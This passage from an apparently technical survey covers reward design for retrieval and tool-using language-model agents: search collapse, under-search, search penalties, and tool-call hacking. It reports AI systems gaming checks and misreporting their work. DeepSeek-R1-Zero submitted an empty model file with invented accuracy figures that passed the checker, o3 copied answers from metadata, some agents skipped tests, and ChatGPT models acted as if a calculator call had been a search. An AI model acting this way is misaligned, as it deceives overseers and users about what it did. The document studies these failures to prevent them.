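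None of these agents exploited the checker, because their behaviour earned no extra reward, so a stricter checker would not have fixed them. The collapsed Qwen runs fell to a reward of zero, and Dou's policy ended at the lowest possible reward. The Llama agent lost reward by not searching, although it looks more like a case of search avoidance. It scored 0.212, while its searching counterpart scored 0.374 under the same exact-match rule.

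### When the score lags behind the reasoning

A falling score confirms a breakdown but can come late. In May 2026, a researcher blogged about a large set of retrained Search-R1 agents. These were Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO or GRPO on questions from either Natural Questions (NQ), where one fact is usually enough, or HotpotQA. In most runs, the test score and the number of searches peaked early and later fell sharply. Some PPO runs also collapsed, so GRPO's comparison within groups can't be the only cause.

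Some outputs became incoherent but still gave correct answers. In one GRPO run, 88 responses matched the reference answer despite containing more than 30 characters from non-Latin scripts. One question asked which of two magazines is a progressive quarterly. The policy's reasoning began in English, turned into fragments of many languages and program code, and ended with the right title. It could have found the answer in a retrieved passage or guessed between the two names. Another question asked for Jared Kushner's father-in-law, which the model could easily answer from memory.

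Exact match gave all 88 of these rollouts full credit, so the score can miss broken reasoning. Without the total number of responses, we can't tell how common this was. Reading a few successful rollouts at each checkpoint would reveal the problem sooner than waiting for the score to fall.

The same runs may also have a fault in answer extraction. In many collapsed rollouts, the extracted answer was "and". The researcher attributes this to the model, but the extraction program may have taken the word from Search-R1's error message, which explains where to put the answer and prints the opening and closing markers with "and" between them. The program should read only text that the policy wrote.

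### What agents do when the retriever is broken

If the outputs are sound, the next possibility is that retrieval lowers the reward. The researcher tested this by training 3-billion-parameter agents with two kinds of broken retriever. One returned three random, unrelated documents for every search, and the other returned nothing.

| Agent | Retriever | Searches per question during training |
|---|---|---|
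| Base model, three runs | Random documents | From about 1.1 to 0 within about 150 steps |
| Base model, PPO, trained on NQ | Empty | From about 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Base model, PPO and GRPO, trained on HotpotQA | Empty | Steady at about 1 |
| Instruct model, PPO, trained on NQ | Empty | Up to 4.5, then 0 when training collapsed |
| Instruct model, GRPO, trained on NQ | Empty | Steady at about 1, then 0 when the outputs degenerated |

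The pattern fits the incentives. Suppose a model answers 25% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 15% after reading misleading documents. Rollouts without a search then earn 0.10 more on average, and training makes them more likely. With an empty retriever, both kinds of rollout are right 25% of the time, so the reward favors neither and the number of searches can drift. The incentives don't explain why the number of searches rose in two of the PPO runs. The researcher suggests that PPO explored more, but did not test this.

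An agent rewarded only for correct answers therefore seems to stop searching when searches reduce its reward, not when they are merely useless. So if the search index fails silently and returns nothing, the search count may stay level or even rise. A team should log how many searches return passages, and read a sample of those passages when the search count falls.

When a claim checker scores the answers, even accurate retrieved passages can lower the reward by contradicting an answer. This may have happened to the medical agent that stopped searching. A developer can test for it by scoring the same answers with and without the retrieved passages.

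The broken-retriever evidence is weak because it comes from a researcher's blog, only three runs used random documents, and all the agents were small. Training collapse could also explain a fall to zero searches, since runs with a working retriever crashed in much the same period. The broken retriever is still the more likely cause, because small base models trained with GRPO and a working retriever kept making about one search. The scores of the three runs would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a policy that had learned to answer from memory would keep some of its accuracy, while a collapsed one would lose nearly all of it.

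The agents treated the two retrievers differently, but that doesn't establish the researcher's further conclusion that they had not learned to reason about whether a tool is useful. A useless search did not reduce the reward, so even a policy that detected an empty retriever would have gained nothing by stopping.

With a working retriever, most 3-billion-parameter base agents in the same set of runs made almost exactly one search whether a question needed one fact or several, which suggests a fixed habit. The 7-billion-parameter agents made 0.6 to 0.9 more searches when a question needed several facts. Training on HotpotQA instead of NQ raised the number of searches by about 0.2 on both types of question. A new mix of training questions can therefore change the average number of searches even if the agents have not learned a shortcut.

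### How to measure under-search

Once breakdown and harmful retrieval are unlikely, the developer has to find out whether the agent needed the searches it skipped. To measure this, Wu and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, split each rollout into steps. For every step without a search, GPT-4o answered the question that the agent was trying to resolve. QwQ-32B then compared GPT-4o's answer with the agent's, and every mismatch counted as under-search.

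| Agent and rollouts | Under-search rate |
|---|---|
| R1-Searcher 7B, all rollouts | 63% |
| R1-Searcher 7B, rollouts with no search | Over 72% |
| Search-R1 7B, all rollouts | 33.98% |
| Search-R1 7B, rollouts with four searches | 48.70% |
| Search-R1 3B, after further GRPO training | 42.04% |

One rollout can contribute several steps without a search, so a rate of 63% doesn't mean that R1-Searcher failed to search on 63% of the questions. GPT-4o can also be wrong.

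Wu and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of facts that the MuSiQue benchmark lists as necessary. R1-Searcher made too few searches on 21.8% of the questions and got 87% of those wrong. It got 68% wrong when the numbers matched, but it also got 83% wrong when it searched more than necessary. Hard questions may lead both to too few or too many searches and to errors, so the comparison can't show that missing searches caused the mistakes.

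### Sorting 100 unsearched questions

A developer can find out more directly by rerunning the agent. Suppose it answers 100 questions without searching and gets 60 right. If each question counts as one step, the 40 errors give an under-search rate of 40%. The developer then runs each question eight more times with search switched off, and once with the agent forced to search.

| First answer, without a search | Eight repeats from memory | With a forced search | Questions |
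|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least seven correct | Not needed for the classification | 48 |
| Correct | Fewer than seven correct | Correct | 12 |
| Wrong | Fewer than seven correct | Correct | 25 |
| Wrong | Fewer than seven correct | Wrong | 15 |

By this test, the agent can answer 48 questions from memory and can't reliably answer the other 52. It should have searched on 37 of those 52, because a search produces the right answer. The simple error rate leaves out 12 of those 37, which the agent guessed correctly, and includes the remaining 15 questions, where searching doesn't help. For those 15, the developer should look at the index, the queries and the agent's reading of the passages.

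The threshold of seven out of eight is a choice, and a question about a medicine's dose may need a stricter one. A question whose answer changes over time needs a search no matter how consistently the model answers from memory. The developer should also judge the answers with references or a panel independent of the training checker. The result of one forced search depends partly on luck, so repeating the search is more reliable.

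The test is more informative when the developer repeats it on the same questions at several checkpoints. Suppose an earlier version of the agent skipped the search on 50 of the 100 questions, and its memory was reliable on 46. If its memory hasn't changed, only 2 of the 50 questions on which it has since stopped searching are in the reliable group. Nearly all the decline in searching is then under-search, even though the agent still answers most of the 100 questions correctly.

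### Skipped checks in frontier models

The search experiments above used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models also leave out work that a checker doesn't inspect, at least in other kinds of task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and processing data. Each task has an honest solution, but the model can also take a shortcut, such as skipping a required verification step, copying the answer from a metadata file or changing the grading code.

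In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a prediction model and evaluate it. It read the submission checker's code and found that the checker never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file along with invented accuracy figures, and the submission passed every automated check. A separate program exposed the shortcut by recomputing the results.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates cover six kinds of exploit, not just skipped verification. They also rest on small samples, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would fit 25 exploits in 180 task attempts. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The gap points to later training, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero relied on reinforcement learning, but that is not the only difference between the two models.

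Thaman reports that simple changes to the environment to close off shortcuts lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing task success. In one case, OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a metadata folder, but solved the task honestly once the folder was gone. Some models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions. All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe the newest systems.

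### Coding agents that run fewer tests

The benchmark measures finished models, so it can't show when a habit developed. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) followed a model, Qwen3.5-9B, as they trained it with GRPO to repair software. The agent earned a reward of 1 if its final patch passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. It could run tests itself before submitting, much as a search agent can look for evidence before answering, but running them earned no direct reward.

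The table compares the first ten updates of each of the two passes through the training tasks.

| Configuration | Test runs per attempt, first pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| GRPO with written advice on repair strategies | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| The same, with added tools and reminders to test | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

The agents may have tested less because they had already seen every task once and needed fewer tests, not because they had become careless. After training with plain GRPO, the agent also solved 47.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, up from 42.2%. A less reassuring possibility is that the agents cut back on testing to save turns. Attempts under plain GRPO averaged 52 turns, with a limit of 60. Tang and colleagues trained each configuration once and say their figures don't establish the cause.

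There is weak evidence that some of the missing tests mattered. After a second model changed the patch-preparation tool to run related tests automatically and warn when one failed, the pass rate rose by 6.3% relative to its previous value. But the comparison used only 184 attempts per version. If about half of them passed, the gain is roughly 3 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 5 points.

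The final evaluation, on 1,442 tasks, provides firmer evidence. Together, all the tool changes made during the second pass raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.3). Automatic testing was only one of those changes, and the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. To isolate the effect of skipped checks, a developer would have to add automatic testing and change nothing else.

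## Discouraging wasted searches without suppressing necessary ones

An agent can also search too much. Searches take time and often cost money, and extra passages can distract the model from an answer it already has. Designers often subtract a small penalty from the reward each time the agent searches. This penalty also discourages searches the agent needs, so newer methods try to penalize only the unnecessary ones.

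### How agents come to search by default

An outcome reward gives the agent no reason to skip a search that helps little or not at all. In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained with such a reward searched in almost every rollout by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%.

They also trained three models with GRPO and an F1 reward, then tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. All three searched on every question they could have answered from memory. The largest, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 2.94 searches per question. Some of the agents in the previous section instead settled on one search or none.

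Extra searches can also lower accuracy, and the best number depends on the question and the model. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) told models to make a fixed number of searches. A 14-billion-parameter model came close to its best accuracy on NQ after one search. On Bamboogle, whose questions need several facts, its accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two on Bamboogle, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the largest number tested.

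### What a search has to be worth

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each search costs $c$. If the agent's chance of being right is $p_0$ from memory and $p_1$ after one search, the search pays when

$$p_1 - c > p_0, \quad\text{or}\quad p_1 - p_0 > c$$

With a charge of 0.1, a search pays only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1.

A designer can instead charge only for searches in rollouts that end in a correct answer. A correct answer after one search then earns $1-c$, so the search pays when

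$$p_1(1-c) > p_0, \quad\text{or}\quad p_1 - p_0 > c\,p_1$$

The table compares the expected rewards for four questions, using invented chances. Answering without a search incurs no penalty, so the expected reward equals the chance of being right from memory.

| Question | Chance from memory | Chance with searches | Reward for searching, every rollout charged | Reward for searching, only correct answers charged |
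|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.97 (one search) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Half-remembered date | 0.85 | 0.93 (one search) | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Obscure fact | 0.05 | 0.12 (one search) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two facts needed | 0.10 | 0.60 (two searches) | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Both penalties discourage the search for the well-known fact, as intended. They also discourage looking up the date, although skipping that search leads to 8 more wrong answers per 100 such questions. For the obscure fact, penalizing every rollout discourages a search that more than doubles the chance of success. The other penalty rarely applies to an agent that is usually wrong, so the search needs to raise the chance of success by only 0.012 to be worthwhile.

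On the last question, if the first search alone raises the chance of a correct answer only from 0.10 to 0.12, a rollout that stops there earns 0.02 when the search penalty applies to every rollout. An agent that hasn't yet tried two searches would therefore learn not to search.

### Why an early charge can stop a policy from learning to search

An untrained policy often writes poor queries and misreads the results. Suppose a search raises its chance of success from 0.20 to only 0.25. With a penalty of 0.1 on every rollout that searches, the expected reward is 0.15 with a search and 0.20 without one, so the policy learns to skip searches. With practice, its chance of success after a search might have reached 0.60, but it no longer gets that practice. Once only 1% of rollouts include a search, 92% of groups of eight contain none, and in those groups GRPO can't compare searching with skipping.

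GRPO's rescaling makes it more harmful to penalize searches when the answer is wrong. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong and four of them searched. With a search penalty of 0.1, those four earn −0.1 and the others earn 0. GRPO rescales these rewards to advantages of −1 for the rollouts that searched and +1 for the rest, however small the penalty is, so training discourages searching on a question that the policy can't yet answer. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all eight rollouts earn 0 and the question has no effect on training.

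Penalizing searches too early in training can reduce accuracy, even when the penalty applies only to correct answers. Tang and colleagues normally add the penalty after their agent's validation score stops improving. When they applied it from the start, average accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter agent fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while searches per question fell only from 1.13 to 0.95.

### A fixed charge and a moving boundary

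In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues penalized searches by a fixed amount. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed at about step 250. They conclude that the agent had avoided searches it needed. Unstable training may also have contributed, because the agents that Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO collapsed within 300 steps without any penalty. The size of the penalty also matters, but Tang and colleagues don't state it.

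A fixed rule has another weakness, since the set of questions that need a search changes during training. The share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of the rise may come from better recall or wording rather than new knowledge, but either way the agent needs fewer searches.

SAAS, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, tracks this boundary by giving the current policy eight attempts at each question, four with search switched off and four with it available. The results determine the charge:

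- If at least two of the four attempts without search are correct, every search costs 0.05.
- If none of them is correct but at least one attempt with search is, the agent pays 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

The method makes two sets of four attempts, one with search and one without, and rewards only fully correct answers. GRPO calculates advantages separately for each set. The method needs no judge and makes no search calls in half of the attempts, but the model can practise searching only in the other half.

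The search penalty has a small loophole because it applies only to fully correct answers. A correct answer after five unnecessary searches scores 0.75. Adding "USA" to "McComb, Mississippi" lowers F1 to 0.8 but avoids the penalty, so the agent scores 0.8 instead. It would score even higher by answering correctly without searching.

### What SAAS saved and what it lost

The table compares SAAS with GRPO, which has no search penalty, on the same models. Accuracy is judged by a language model and averaged over the seven benchmarks.

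| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, GRPO | Searches, SAAS | Known questions searched, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 | 47.5% |

"Known questions" are those that the model can answer from memory. GRPO agents searched on all of them.

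SAAS lowers accuracy on harder questions by more than the average shows, although Tang and colleagues say that it maintains accuracy. On the three benchmarks where one fact is usually enough, the 7-billion-parameter agent stayed within 0.6 percentage points of GRPO. On the three that require several facts, it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue questions need two to four facts, yet the agent's searches fell from 3.63 to 1.30 per question. SAAS probably removed some necessary searches along with the wasted ones.

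Whether this is a good trade depends on the value of a correct answer. On HotpotQA, the agent made 2.06 fewer searches and lost 4.0 points, so each skipped search would have raised its chance of success by about 0.02 on average, less than the 0.05 penalty for searching. A designer whose users ask about medicine doses may still want the agent to make those searches.

Four attempts also give a rough estimate of what the model knows. If its memory is right 30% of the time, at least two of four attempts succeed in 35% of cases, and SAAS then penalizes every search. At 70%, this happens in 92% of cases.

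Rescaling rewards by their standard deviation can make such a penalty discourage a useful search. Suppose memory is right 70% of the time and a search raises this to 90%. After the penalty, the average reward is 0.855 for searching and 0.70 for answering from memory. But if two of the four attempts search and two don't, all four are correct about 40% of the time. Rescaling then turns a reward difference of 0.05 into an advantage of −1 for each searching attempt. Averaged over all possible results, the advantages of the two searching attempts add up to −0.39, so training discourages searching even though it raises the average reward. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would avoid this.

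SAAS's gain from tracking the boundary is less certain. When Tang and colleagues fixed the boundary before training, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. But it also fell, to 43.7% and 43.0%, when they required three or four correct attempts from memory before penalizing every search. Those stricter rules penalize fewer searches, so accuracy should have moved towards the 46.5% of the agent without a penalty. Variation between training runs could explain much of these differences.

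### Using the shortest successful rollout as a reference

An earlier method also estimates need by comparing rollouts. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Hongru Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a reward for optimal tool calls (OTC). They report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), which proposes another way to control tool calls, OTC estimates how many calls are needed by taking the fewest used in any correct rollout in a group. This estimate requires no extra rollouts or model calls.

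One lucky guess can distort a reference based on the shortest correct rollout. If four of eight rollouts skip the search and each has a 15% chance of guessing correctly, at least one succeeds 48% of the time. The reference then drops to zero searches, and every search in the other rollouts looks wasteful. The reference also changes with the policy, as *CARE-PO* points out, so an agent that starts to search too little can lower the reference for its later training. SAAS also uses the shortest correct rollout, but only when every attempt from memory has failed.

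The effect of OTC on accuracy is disputed. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a rival method for mathematics, reports a 14.2% drop in exact match for OTC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The comparison is uneven, because it allowed OTC up to three tool calls and its own method only one.

OTC also reports a gain of up to 215.4% in tool productivity, the ratio of correct answers to tool calls. Like the efficiency scores for shorter reasoning, this ratio can hide a loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter SAAS agent gave 0.56 correct answers per search, compared with 0.19 for GRPO, but SAAS answered fewer questions correctly.

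Liuji Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that uniform charges suppress useful exploration on hard questions. Their method, EAPO, makes the charge smaller when more rollouts fail. At least 2 of the 16 rollouts per question must use no tools. If a share $d$ of the rollouts is wrong, a rollout with $k$ more calls than the shortest correct one has its reward multiplied by

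$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta k}$$

With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.5, two extra calls reduce the reward by 55% when 14 of the 16 rollouts are correct, but by only 8% when 2 are. The weakness is that $d$ counts rollouts with and without searches together, so a question can look easy because searching works well. If one of the tool-free rollouts guesses correctly, the reference is zero and EAPO penalizes the necessary searches almost in full.

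On four benchmarks whose questions need several facts, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with EAPO averaged 51.6 F1 and 2.08 tool calls, compared with 46.8 F1 and 2.87 tool calls with GRPO. EAPO also gives more weight to uncertain words in correct rollouts, so its penalty on tool calls may not explain the gain in F1.

### Asking a judge whether a tool was necessary

A judge can assess each tool call separately. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 Nano the question, the kind of tool and the query, and had it judge whether a competent model could answer without the tool. Each call judged unnecessary received a penalty of 0.5, whether or not the final answer was correct. The method needs one judge call for every tool call.

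They designed this reward for a different problem, in which an agent searches because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and added a label resembling a web-index entry to every factual question. Adding the same label to school-level mathematics problems then raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. When they trained with the judge's penalty, the search rate was 0.2% with or without the label.

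This shows that the penalty can remove useless searches, but not that it preserves useful ones. Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics, where web search is rarely needed. They trained each version once, for 30 steps.

The judge's standard also doesn't suit a small policy, which may need to search for facts that a competent model can recall. If the judge wrongly rejects one necessary search in five, the average penalty on necessary searches is 0.1, the same as the flat penalty in the break-even calculation. The instructions also tell the judge to treat double-checking as unnecessary, which would be unsuitable for questions about medicine doses.

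### Reading need from the policy's internal state

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, estimate need from the policy itself without repeated attempts at every question. They train a small classifier on the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it has computed by the end of the prompt. The classifier predicts the chance $b$ that the current policy can answer without retrieval. A second classifier estimates the chance $d$ that the answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved passages. A correct answer then earns

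$$\begin{cases} 1 + \alpha\, b & \text{without a search} \\ 1 + \lambda\, d\,(1-b) - \eta\,[\text{more than one search}] & \text{with a search} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is 1 if the agent made at least two searches and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones. With invented weights of $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$ and a $d$ of 0.9, a correct answer after one search earns more than a correct answer from memory if $b$ is below 0.47.

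The classifiers become outdated as the policy changes, so Cheng and colleagues retrain them every 25 updates on 300 separate questions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. By step 150, the original classifier for $b$ had an AUC of about 0.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, no better than chance, while a retrained one reached about 0.8.

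The estimate can also be wrong because the training label for $b$ comes from a single answer per question, which can't distinguish steady knowledge from a lucky guess. And an answer counts as correct if the reference appears anywhere in its text, which makes the policy look more knowledgeable than it is. Both errors can reward skipping a necessary search.

On NQ, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.512 on exact match with 1.86 searches per question, averaged over four seeds. Search-R1 scored 0.417 with 3.09 searches in the same setup. The agent's accuracy advantage over the best competing methods is within the statistical uncertainty. But the estimate of need does seem to help. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the need scores of searched answers while training a 3-billion-parameter agent, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 0.368 to 0.341 and searches rose from 2.81 to 3.20.

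They also tested SAAS, which made about a third fewer searches on NQ than Search-R1. In the SAAS paper, it made over 60% fewer than plain GRPO. The two comparisons used different baselines and search limits, but a team still shouldn't expect the larger reduction in every setup.

### Testing the answer after each search

Sun and colleagues ask the policy for a provisional answer after every search. The sufficient depth, $t_c$, is the number of searches made when that answer first exactly matches the reference. Each search up to that point adds about $0.4/t_c - 0.05$ to the reward, and each later one subtracts 0.1. The total bonus for stopping on time is therefore 0.35 when one search is enough, 0.30 for two and 0.25 for three. If no provisional answer is correct, each search adds 0.025, so the agent has a small reason to keep trying.

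This estimate requires one extra generated answer per search, and a lucky guess can make it wrong. If the policy must choose between two magazines, it may guess the right one before any passage shows which is correct, and the search that would confirm the guess then incurs a 0.1 penalty. Exact match can cause the opposite error. If the policy's answer is correct but worded differently from the reference, every further search still looks useful.

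AutoSearch tests answers only after a search, so it seems to remove later searches rather than the first. The average number of searches was at least 1.03 on every benchmark. Over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.27 searches and 48.0% exact match, compared with 2.36 searches and 46.8% for Search-R1. For the 3-billion-parameter agent, removing the efficiency reward raised searches from 1.36 to 3.28 and lowered exact match from 44.3% to 43.3%, so most of the additional searches were of little use.

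### The same three searches under five charges

The rollout about the perfume Curious made three searches, and the last added nothing. The table assumes that the policy couldn't answer from memory and that another correct rollout used only two searches.

| Reward design | First two searches | Third search |
|---|---|---|
| Flat charge of 0.1 | −0.1 each | −0.1 |
| SAAS | Free | −0.05 |
| Judge of necessity | Free if the judge finds them necessary, otherwise −0.5 each | Probably −0.5 |
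| Search-G1 | One deduction, for making a second search | No further deduction |
| AutoSearch | +0.15 each | −0.1 |

Search-G1 penalizes the second search, which the answer needs, and adds no penalty for the third. Its reward for relying on evidence may outweigh the penalty, but a designer whose questions often need several facts should start the penalty at a later search.

SAAS, Search-G1 and AutoSearch all treat a search as necessary only if it helps the policy match a reference answer. All three were tested on a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where the right answer never changes. If answers change over time or users need a source, the designer should exempt at least the first search from any penalty, regardless of whether it is estimated to be necessary. The designer should also report accuracy separately for questions that need one fact and questions that need several, because SAAS's losses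 on the 7-billion-parameter model were concentrated in questions that need several.

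## Rewarding the use of evidence rather than the act of searching

A penalty for searching can only make an agent search less. The simplest way to correct an agent that avoids searching is to give it a bonus for every rollout that includes a search. The medical agent started searching again when it received such a bonus. But an agent can also earn the bonus by sending a careless query, ignoring the results and answering from memory.

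When every rollout for a question is wrong and only some of them searched, GRPO's rescaling magnifies even a tiny bonus for searching, just as it magnifies a penalty. Training therefore strongly pushes the policy to search on questions where its searches have not yet helped.

A policy can earn a high reward for well-formed tool calls and correct answers even when its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking*. It can happen without an explicit search bonus, because an outcome reward doesn't measure whether the evidence had any influence either.

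Tool calls that only look like research have also appeared in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's models, where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. In sampled ChatGPT traffic, an automatic grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues class it as reward hacking but don't describe the reward behind it, so the case doesn't show that a search bonus causes the behaviour. It is also hard to measure outside real use. By replaying older conversations with GPT-5.4, they predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000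 turns, about a twentieth of the real one, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live system.

### How tool-call hacking showed itself

Ma and colleagues studied DeepResearcher, a web agent that its developers had trained with rewards for format and correct answers. They also retrained it with an additional source, a knowledge graph (a database of facts about how people, places and things are connected). To see whether the agent was using its tools selectively, they tracked the entropy of its tool calls:

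$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$, and $K$ is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. DeepResearcher's value fell during training. The retrained version ended up making 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it finds.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. An agent that rarely opens a page may be ignoring evidence, or it may find enough in the search-result snippets. Entropy could also fall because one tool really is best for the training questions.

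Ma and colleagues' other observation comes closer to the definition. They replaced the text that a tool returned with the word "content" and kept the surrounding structure. DeepResearcher carried on as if it had received evidence, writing that it had found the information and would now check something else. They say they saw this consistently, but they show one example and give no count.

### What Proof-of-Use rewards

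Their remedy makes the agent declare what it used. Every passage a tool returns has an identifier. After each tool call, and before it continues reasoning, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, list the identifiers of the passages it relies on. Three rewards are based on these declarations.

The *citation reward* gives a step +1 if the declaration is well formed, the verdict matches the list, and every identifier exists. Otherwise the step gets −1. The reward for the rollout, $R_{\text{cite}}$, is the average over all steps after a tool call, or 0 if the agent never called a tool. Because this checks only the declaration's form and consistency, an agent can earn the maximum reward by declaring every result unhelpful and citing nothing, or by declaring every result helpful and citing all of it.

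The *evidence-sensitivity reward* tests whether the verdict depends on the passages. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy assigns to "helpful" given the real tool output, and $q'$ the probability given an altered version.

- If the policy said "helpful", the software replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is $q - q'$.
- If the policy said "not helpful", the software replaces one passage with a model-written text that seems relevant to the query. The reward is $q' - q$.

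A policy earns 0.7 if its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when its evidence is removed, and 0 if it outputs "helpful" regardless of the evidence. In the main runs, Ma and colleagues tested one step per rollout, chosen at random from those with a valid declaration.

The *answer-support reward*, $R_{\text{ans}}$, is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how well the cited passages support the final answer. It is 0 if the agent made no tool call. Training mixes it with a score for correctness, $R_{\text{anc}}$:

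$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{anc}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar c)\big)$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of the policy's correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight changes, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With invented values of $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, support gets 95% of the weight when the policy is right 20% of the time, and 5% when it is right 80% of the time. A weak policy can therefore learn from well-supported answers early in training, even if few of them are correct.

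If the format is valid, the total reward is the average of the three parts, with $R_{\text{pt}}$ for evidence sensitivity:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pt}} + R_a}{3}$$

An invalid format earns −1.

Two thirds of this total don't depend on the answer. With the weights above, a wrong answer earns 0.88 early in training and 0.58 late if its declarations are perfect, its evidence sensitivity is 0.7 and the cited passages fully support it. A correct answer from memory without a search earns 0.02 early and 0.32 late. The agent therefore has a strong reason to search, even on questions where it doesn't need to.

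### Why altering the evidence tells more than counting citations

Suppose two agents are asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Both run the same search, cite the same passage naming McComb as her birthplace, and answer "McComb, Mississippi", but one got the answer from the passage and the other already remembered it. Their rollouts can be identical word for word, so counting citations cannot distinguish them.

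A developer can test whether an agent used a retrieved passage by changing "McComb" to "Natchez" in the passage and running the last step again. An agent that relied on the passage will now answer "Natchez" or point out that this conflicts with what it knows, while one that ignored it will still answer "McComb" without comment. Sampling alone can change an answer, so the developer also needs a control that edits an irrelevant sentence. If relevant edits change 70 of 100 answers and irrelevant ones change 10, the evidence seems to affect about 60 answers.

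The evidence-sensitivity reward is a weaker version of this test, because it depends on whether the policy judges the passages helpful rather than on its answer. A policy could learn to recognise relevant passages, call them helpful, and still answer from memory. The edits are also crude, because the policy can spot text on an unrelated topic by its vocabulary and pass without checking whether the passage states the fact it needs.

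Watching the answer is risky as a basis for reward, because an agent rewarded for answering "Natchez" learns to believe whatever it retrieves. The model-written texts in Proof-of-Use carry some of this risk too, since they may be false and the policy earns more when they raise its confidence. It seems safer to use factual edits only for measurement, or to restrict them to invented people and places about which the policy has no prior knowledge.

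### What Proof-of-Use achieved

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example rollouts by GPT-5 and then trained it with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table gives averages over seven question-answering benchmarks. A language model judged the accuracy.

| Agent | Judged accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5 rollouts only | 41.9% | 35.5 |
| DeepResearcher | 61.8% | 53.9 |
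| DeepResearcher, retrained with the extra source | 60.2% | 52.6 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4% | 57.2 |

Proof-of-Use had the highest judged accuracy on all seven benchmarks, but another agent had a higher F1 on three of them. The training reward also included a model's verdict on correctness, which may partly explain why the gain is larger in judged accuracy than in F1. The comparison with the retrained DeepResearcher doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards either, because only the Proof-of-Use agent started from GPT-5's examples.

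A test with unfamiliar tools gives some evidence that the Proof-of-Use agent attends to what it retrieves. On two sets of biomedical questions, Ma and colleagues gave both agents a medical-paper search tool that neither had seen in training, then added a tool irrelevant to the task. The irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's scores from 38.9 to 31.8 and from 42.1 to 37.6. The Proof-of-Use agent's scores fell only slightly, from 45.6 to 43.9 and from 48.7 to 48.3.

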